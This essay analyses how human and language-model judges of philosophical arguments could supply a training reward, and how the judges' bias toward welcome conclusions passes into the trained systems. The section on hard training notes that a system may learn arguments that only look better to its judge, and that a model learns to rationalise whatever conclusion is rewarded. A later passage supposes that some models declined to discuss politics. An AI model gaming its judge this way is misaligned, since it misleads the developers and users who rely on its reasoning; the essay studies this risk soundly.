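*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tasks people want AI systems to do, such as planning for the risks of AI, offer little practical feedback and require the sort of argument that philosophers use. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls a question "conceptual" if it has no accessible correct answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by debating it.

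Their proposal rests on the claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. For example, philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but people on both sides can see that trolley cases are a more central objection to it than puzzles about infinite amounts of happiness. They can also see that the puzzles hardly matter if the utilitarian has limited her theory to finite cases.

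The researchers collected short texts defending a position and critiques of those texts. They rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including how central the point it attacks is, how well the attack succeeds, how much of the critique is correct, and an overall score. None of the scales measures agreement with the position.

In one text, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because that premise is only about what somebody believes. Another critique is that the second premise is really a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The raters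 gave this one between 0.95 and 1. A utilitarian and a Kantian could easily agree on both verdicts.

The first version of the dataset contained 951 critiques, and even the short ones took 5 to 15 minutes each to rate. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, says a later version has 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that researchers have used the ratings to train a language model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to predict the experts' scores. They see this as a step towards a reward model.

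Bentham's Bulldog proposes a more ambitious plan in *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for the research organization Forethought. Philosophers would grade AI systems on "philosophical competence, not agreement", and developers would use the grades to improve the systems. The improved systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can write, as most readers of good philosophers seem able to do. But any slant in the first philosophers' grades could pass to every later generation.

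### What agreement between raters can show

Cooper and colleagues tested how far raters agree by having four people independently rate the same 52 critiques, while two others rated some of them. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, with instructions to change a score only for reasons to do with the critique, not because others disagreed. On a combined measure, individuals' ratings differed from the final average by about 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards.

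In one case, the raters largely agreed about how strong a critique was, although they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. The proposal needs this kind of agreement, but this is a single example. One of the three large disagreements that remained was over how compelling a thought experiment was. The researchers acknowledge that their own intuitions influenced such ratings, and that people's intuitions about examples are often closely tied to their overall views. A critique may also simply deny something contested, such as the existence of God, in which case a rater can't score it without taking a side. The researchers found that unclear wording caused far more disagreement than this did, but say that other raters might have given different results.

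Agreement between raters also can't distinguish good judgement from shared bias, because two raters with the same commitments will agree whether they both judge a critique fairly or both overrate it by the same amount. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the first version of the dataset. A reward model trained mainly on her ratings would learn both her standards of argument and any preference she had for particular conclusions.

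### A model of discernment and bias

Suppose a judge scores an argument as follows:

score = δ·*q* + β·*c* + noise.

Here *q* is the argument's quality, from 0 to 1, and *c* is +1 if its conclusion is congenial to the judge and −1 if uncongenial. The number δ measures discernment, or how much the score rises with quality, and β measures bias. (In the previous section, β stood for the strength of training.) Noise is random error, which averages out over many ratings.

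An AI system produces two answers to a moral question. Answer A is better argued (*q* = 0.6), but 80 per cent of the judges dislike its conclusion. Answer B is weaker (*q* = 0.4), but its conclusion suits the same 80 per cent and displeases the rest. If δ is 1 and β is 0.2, the average scores are

A: 0.6 + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.48,

B: 0.4 + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.52.

B wins because it gains 0.24 from bias, while A gains only 0.20 from quality. The table shows the results if reflection raises δ to 1.5 and changes β as each hypothesis predicts.

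| Judges | δ | β | A's advantage from quality | B's advantage from bias | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reflection | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | B |
| After, correction | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.12 | A |
| After, constant gap | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.24 | A |
| After, amplification | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | B |

A panel split evenly between people who welcome A and people who welcome B would prefer A in every row, because the two groups' biases would cancel out.

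The ratio of bias (β) to discernment (δ) determines which answer wins. With these two answers and this panel, B wins whenever β is more than a sixth of δ. In the amplification row, both have risen by half, so the ratio and the winner are the same as before reflection. If β had risen only to 0.24, reflection would have made A the winner even though it widened the congeniality gap. So a developer only needs to show that reflection increases discernment by a larger proportion than it increases bias.

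A reward from reflective judges would probably favour welcome conclusions about political headlines. In estimates from the meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues, people with lower reflection scores called true headlines true 33 percentage points more often than false ones, compared with 54 points for people with higher scores. The partisan gap, which is how much more often people called headlines true when they suited their own side, was 8 points for the less reflective group and 11 for the more reflective one. The more reflective group was therefore more biased in absolute terms, but its bias was about a sixth smaller relative to its ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

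Reflection may help less with philosophical arguments. Reflective people can reject many false headlines just by noticing that they are outlandish, but few errors in ethics are so easy to spot. In the example, if reflection raised δ only to 1.1 and left β at 0.2, B would still win by 0.24 to 0.22.

The result also depends on whether judges score the answers or choose between them, as raters of language models usually do. Under a constant gap, each of the judges who welcome B scores it 0.1 higher than A, while each of the others scores A 0.7 higher. A has the higher average score. But if everyone votes for the answer they scored higher, and noise is small, B wins by 80 per cent to 20. A panel split evenly between the two groups would tie. With more noise A can win, because judges with a slight preference will often vote the other way. The Bradley–Terry formula, for example, gives B about 49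 per cent of the votes. Developers who want to limit bias still have a reason to collect scores, which record how strongly the minority prefers the better answer.

### Why hard training magnifies a small bias

Besides ranking two finished answers, developers train a system to find answers that score highly, and the sycophancy calculation showed how this can turn a slight preference into a large one. A preference for welcome conclusions also matters more as a system gets better at arguing for either side, because the difference in quality between its best arguments for each side shrinks while the bonus for a welcome conclusion stays the same.

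Suppose the arguments a system can produce for each side vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1, so neither side has better arguments overall. The judges have a δ of 1 and give the welcome side a bonus of 0.24, as in the table's first row. If the system writes one argument for each side and submits the one that would score higher, it will submit the welcome conclusion 71 per cent of the time. If it writes ten for each side and submits the one that would score highest, it will submit the welcome conclusion about 97 per cent of the time. The best of ten arguments is usually close to 1 on both sides, so the bonus nearly always determines which side scores higher.

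Hard training can also favour unwelcome conclusions. If the best possible argument for the welcome side has a quality of only 0.7, because that side is wrong, it can score at most 0.94 with the bonus. An excellent argument for the other side can score 1, and a long enough search will find it. Hard training therefore favours a welcome conclusion only if the bonus is larger than the difference in quality between the best arguments for each side.

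That assumes the system raises its score by writing better arguments. It may instead find arguments that only look better to the judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* expects this to be "a major challenge" for anyone who optimizes a model against its judge. In the paper's tests, before training, Qwen gave scores of 0.9 or more to 29 per cent of the very weak critiques written by language models and 10 per cent of those written by people. Training on expert ratings reduced both figures to zero. But the critiques were fixed, and none came from a system trained to fool that judge.

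*Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) gives an example of what happens when δ is zero. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues trained models to predict how a particular person or party had answered political questions. A model wrote a short rationale and then an answer, and received its main reward if the answer matched. It also received rewards for format and length, but none for the quality of the reasoning.

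One question was whether unequal chances in life are "not really that big a problem". Before it was trained on the answers of a right-leaning American, Llama 3.1 8B disagreed and wrote that everyone deserves an equal shot. Afterwards, it agreed and wrote that some inequality gives people a reason to work hard and innovate. Both replies were fluent. The training succeeded, since the researchers wanted the model to imitate that person, but it also shows that a model can learn to supply respectable reasons for whatever conclusion is rewarded.

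Developers could avoid some of this by using the judges' scores only to check a system they had trained in another way. The scores would be just as biased, but training would not have rewarded arguments that exploit the bias. The developers would then need another way to make the system good at philosophy.

### Biases that every judge shares

A panel cancels out a bias only when its judges are evenly split on it. If every judge welcomes B, then B gains 0.40 from bias when β is 0.2, which is more than A gains from quality even after reflection has raised δ to 1.5. Adding more judges who welcome B would make the wrong result more certain.

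People recruiting a panel of judges may not notice the commitments that all the judges share. An eighteenth-century panel with equal numbers of rationalists and empiricists would have looked balanced, but probably wouldn't have fairly scored an argument that women should vote. Carlsmith discusses whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. A panel could include equal numbers of people for and against this, but all of them would be human, and most would hope to benefit from medical research.

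Shared bias also weakens a check that Bentham's Bulldog suggests for the plan in which AI systems grade their successors. Developers would train several different systems and trust the conclusions they converge on. Convergence would be good evidence if the systems reached their conclusions independently, but systems that all descend from graders with the same blind spot could converge on the same mistake.

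### When a conclusion is a reason to doubt the argument

Calling β "bias" assumes that judges should ignore an argument's conclusion when they score it. Many philosophers would disagree. If an apparently sound argument concludes that torturing people for fun is fine, most of them would infer that one of its premises is false, even if they couldn't say which.

This inference is valid. Suppose an argument has three independent premises that each look 90 per cent likely, and together they logically imply the conclusion. The chance that all three are true is 73 per cent, so the conclusion must be at least that likely. A reader who thinks the conclusion is only 5 per cent likely must either accept it or lower her confidence in the premises, and both responses are consistent with the laws of probability. If she keeps her 5 per cent, she must give at least one premise a probability of 37 per cent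 or less, although it looked 90 per cent likely when she considered it alone.

Philosophers usually decide by reflective equilibrium, which Carlsmith describes as going back and forth between general principles and intuitions about cases, and revising either when they conflict. Intuitions can be overruled, as when someone who starts out thinking it is fine to eat meat concludes that it isn't, but they carry some weight. A judge who marks an argument down because its conclusion is hard to believe may therefore be using this method well, in which case part of β would be good judgement.

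How much weight a conviction deserves depends on where it came from. Nearly everyone who considers whether torture for fun is wrong concludes that it is, and that belief doesn't obviously serve anyone's interests. An 80–20 split, as in the example, gives a conviction weaker support. The majority may be right, but 20 per cent of a careful panel don't find the conclusion incredible, and the other judges ought to consider why.

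Even a reasonable conviction can mislead users if it affects how judges score an argument. If judges mark arguments down for implausible conclusions, the system may learn to argue for plausible ones. A user who reads several such arguments may take them as new support for what she already believed, when they partly reflect the judges' prior beliefs. She probably shares those beliefs, so she would be counting them twice. Judges could reduce this problem by scoring separately how well the premises support the conclusion and how likely they think the conclusion is. Cooper and colleagues take a step in this direction by using separate scales. But judges still have to decide how plausible the premises are, and an unwelcome conclusion can influence that too.

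A deeper difficulty for the model is that, as Carlsmith thinks, some philosophical questions, especially in ethics, may have no objectively correct answer, and people may still care about extending their moral concepts in their own way. On this view, quality depends partly on the judges' commitments. He compares "whose version of philosophy?" with the familiar question of whom an AI system should be aligned to. Choosing an even panel would then mean giving several versions of philosophy equal weight, not removing error. Someone who accepts this can still object to some kinds of bias, since a judge who marks down a valid step for supporting a conclusion she dislikes is failing by her own standards.

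### Measuring and reducing the bias

The most direct way to measure β is to show judges pairs of arguments with the same structure and opposite conclusions. If the two arguments are equally good, the one with the welcome conclusion should score 2β higher on average, or 0.4 when β is 0.2. Developers could then choose judges whose scores differ less, or correct the scores.

It is hard to find pairs of arguments that are equally good. Reversing the conclusion of an argument about animal rights usually means changing a premise, and the new premise may be less plausible. Experiments with matched studies had the same problem. Pairs work best for faults that don't depend on the subject, such as circular reasoning or the confusion about "ought" in the Aunt Dahlia critique. A judge's prior beliefs don't justify forgiving circular reasoning only when she likes the conclusion.

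Hiding the conclusion until judges have scored the premises and reasoning would stop it from influencing those scores. Celniker and Ditto hid a study's result in this way. The method works less well for philosophical arguments, because the first premise often reveals the conclusion and trained philosophers will recognize the famous arguments. It also removes useful information. Cooper and colleagues favour scoring arguments partly because people judge them better in context. They discuss a text written to argue that choosing a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. A critic replies by assuming that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for some particular person. The strength of this reply depends on whether the rater also considers the known objections to that assumption, and she would find it hard to score the reply without knowing what it is meant to refute.

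Mixed panels are easier to arrange, and in the model they work well when developers know which disagreements matter and average the judges' scores. But a small panel can be unbalanced by chance. If a developer picks ten judges at random from an evenly divided population, about 5 per cent of the time at least eight of them will welcome B, enough for B to win before reflection. Recruiting five from each side prevents this for one disagreement, but a panel can't be balanced on every question at once, because the side people take on free will, for example, may not predict their view of animal experiments.

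Developers could also give more weight to judges who do well on questions with known answers. Bentham's Bulldog credits Carl Shulman with a version of this for AI systems. Developers would train several systems to reason in different ways, such as by giving more or less weight to intuitions or simplicity. They would see which did best on mathematics, science and forecasting, and trust that one on philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that methods that work for testable questions may not work for philosophy, and that correct moral views may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

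In the model, weighting by accuracy selects for a high δ but doesn't directly change β. Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment with tables of figures fits this, because more numerate people were more accurate but had the same partisan gap. Weighting could still help, since A wins in the constant gap row. But it can also unbalance a panel. If most of the accurate judges share an outlook, perhaps because they went to similar universities, that outlook will count for more.

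A developer could instead look for judges who do equally well on settled questions whether they like or dislike the answers. This would target the bias itself, but the test would have to be long. If someone answers 20 questions of each kind and gets about 70 per cent right, the gap between their two scores has a margin of error of 28 percentage points, which is larger than most of the gaps in the political experiments. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 160 questions of each kind. Even then, a person who is fair about crime statistics may not be fair about ethics.

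### Language models as judges

Language models can read far more arguments than human experts can, and some already agree with experts fairly well. GPT-5 did best in the first tests by Cooper and colleagues. On critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, its scores differed from Cooper's by 0.21 on their combined measure, compared with 0.14 for Oesterheld's. Other models made elementary mistakes. Claude Opus 4, for example, gave 0.9 to the Aunt Dahlia critique that the three experts scored at or near zero.

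Letting those models reason at length before answering made little difference to how well they ranked critiques. The researchers suspect that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming. Reasoning may help newer models more, since in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* it reduced the ranking error of Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.065 to 0.050. But all these tests treat the experts' ratings as correct, so a model that copied an expert's bias would score better than one that corrected it.

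A model might also have less stake in a conclusion than a person. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four experiments on political motivation. In one of the original experiments, Americans who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. The models' responses did not closely follow the human pattern in any of the four experiments.

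A model can fail to match biased humans because it is unbiased, because it has a different bias, or because its answers are erratic, so the mismatch doesn't show that it would judge fairly. In two of the experiments, people and models also rated the arguments for and against a policy. Among people, support for the policy was closely related to how much stronger they found the arguments for it than those against it (rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 across the experimental conditions). Among the models, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in one experiment and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. Either the models' opinions depended less on their assessments of the arguments, or those assessments were less reliable.

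Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four comparisons, and missing answers were more common in some conditions than in others. Some models may have declined to discuss politics. Others may have reached the researchers' limit on response length, since reasoning models had struggled with a tighter limit in early tests. If a judge often gave no score on contested questions, the reward would depend more on the uncontested ones.

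Developers could try to build a mixed panel by telling copies of one model to answer as different people. Pate and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dash and others in which models given traits such as a political affiliation behaved in ways that resembled human motivated reasoning. Pate and colleagues' own tests with demographic descriptions did not reproduce the human results. If personas do make the models biased, those biases would have to be equal and opposite to cancel out.

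In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) told six small models to answer as a left-leaning or right-leaning social media user and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse a text. Some of the texts used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear.

| Texts | Left-leaning persona | Right-leaning persona | Difference |
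|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets without these techniques | 3.36 | 3.43 | 0.1 |
| Tweets with them | 2.41 | 3.43 | 1.0 |
| News without them | 3.15 | 3.39 | 0.2 |
| News with them | 3.04 | 3.55 | 0.5 |

The left-leaning persona marked the manipulative tweets down by almost a point, while the right-leaning persona didn't mark them down. The manipulative tweets were about the war in Ukraine and may have appealed more to the right. Or the models may have reproduced a stereotype of conservatives as people who don't mind slogans. In either case, averaging the two personas would not give a balanced panel's verdict. Endorsing a tweet is also different from scoring an argument, so the numbers don't apply directly to a reward for good reasoning.

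Personas can affect a language model's competence as well as its opinions. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), an older study that included ChatGPT-3.5, found that telling a language model to answer as a physically disabled person lowered its scores on reasoning tests by 33 per cent on average, compared with answering as an able-bodied person. In the model above, the persona changed δ, although the questions had nothing to do with disability.

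Training a separate model on each real person's answers avoids some of these stereotypes, but it can still shift the balance of political views. Berdoz and colleagues trained models to imitate 18 Swiss parliamentary candidates, and the models were more centrist and more conservative than the candidates.

Language models are clearly easier to test for bias than people are. A person who has just read an argument will recognize the matching argument for the opposite conclusion, and may adjust her score to look consistent. A model can score each argument in a separate session with no memory of the other, and can do so for thousands of pairs. This makes β much easier to measure in a model than in a philosopher, provided that somebody can write pairs of equally good arguments. A bias that the model shares with the people who write the pairs would be harder to measure, because they may sincerely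 believe that the argument for the conclusion they like is no better than the opposing one.
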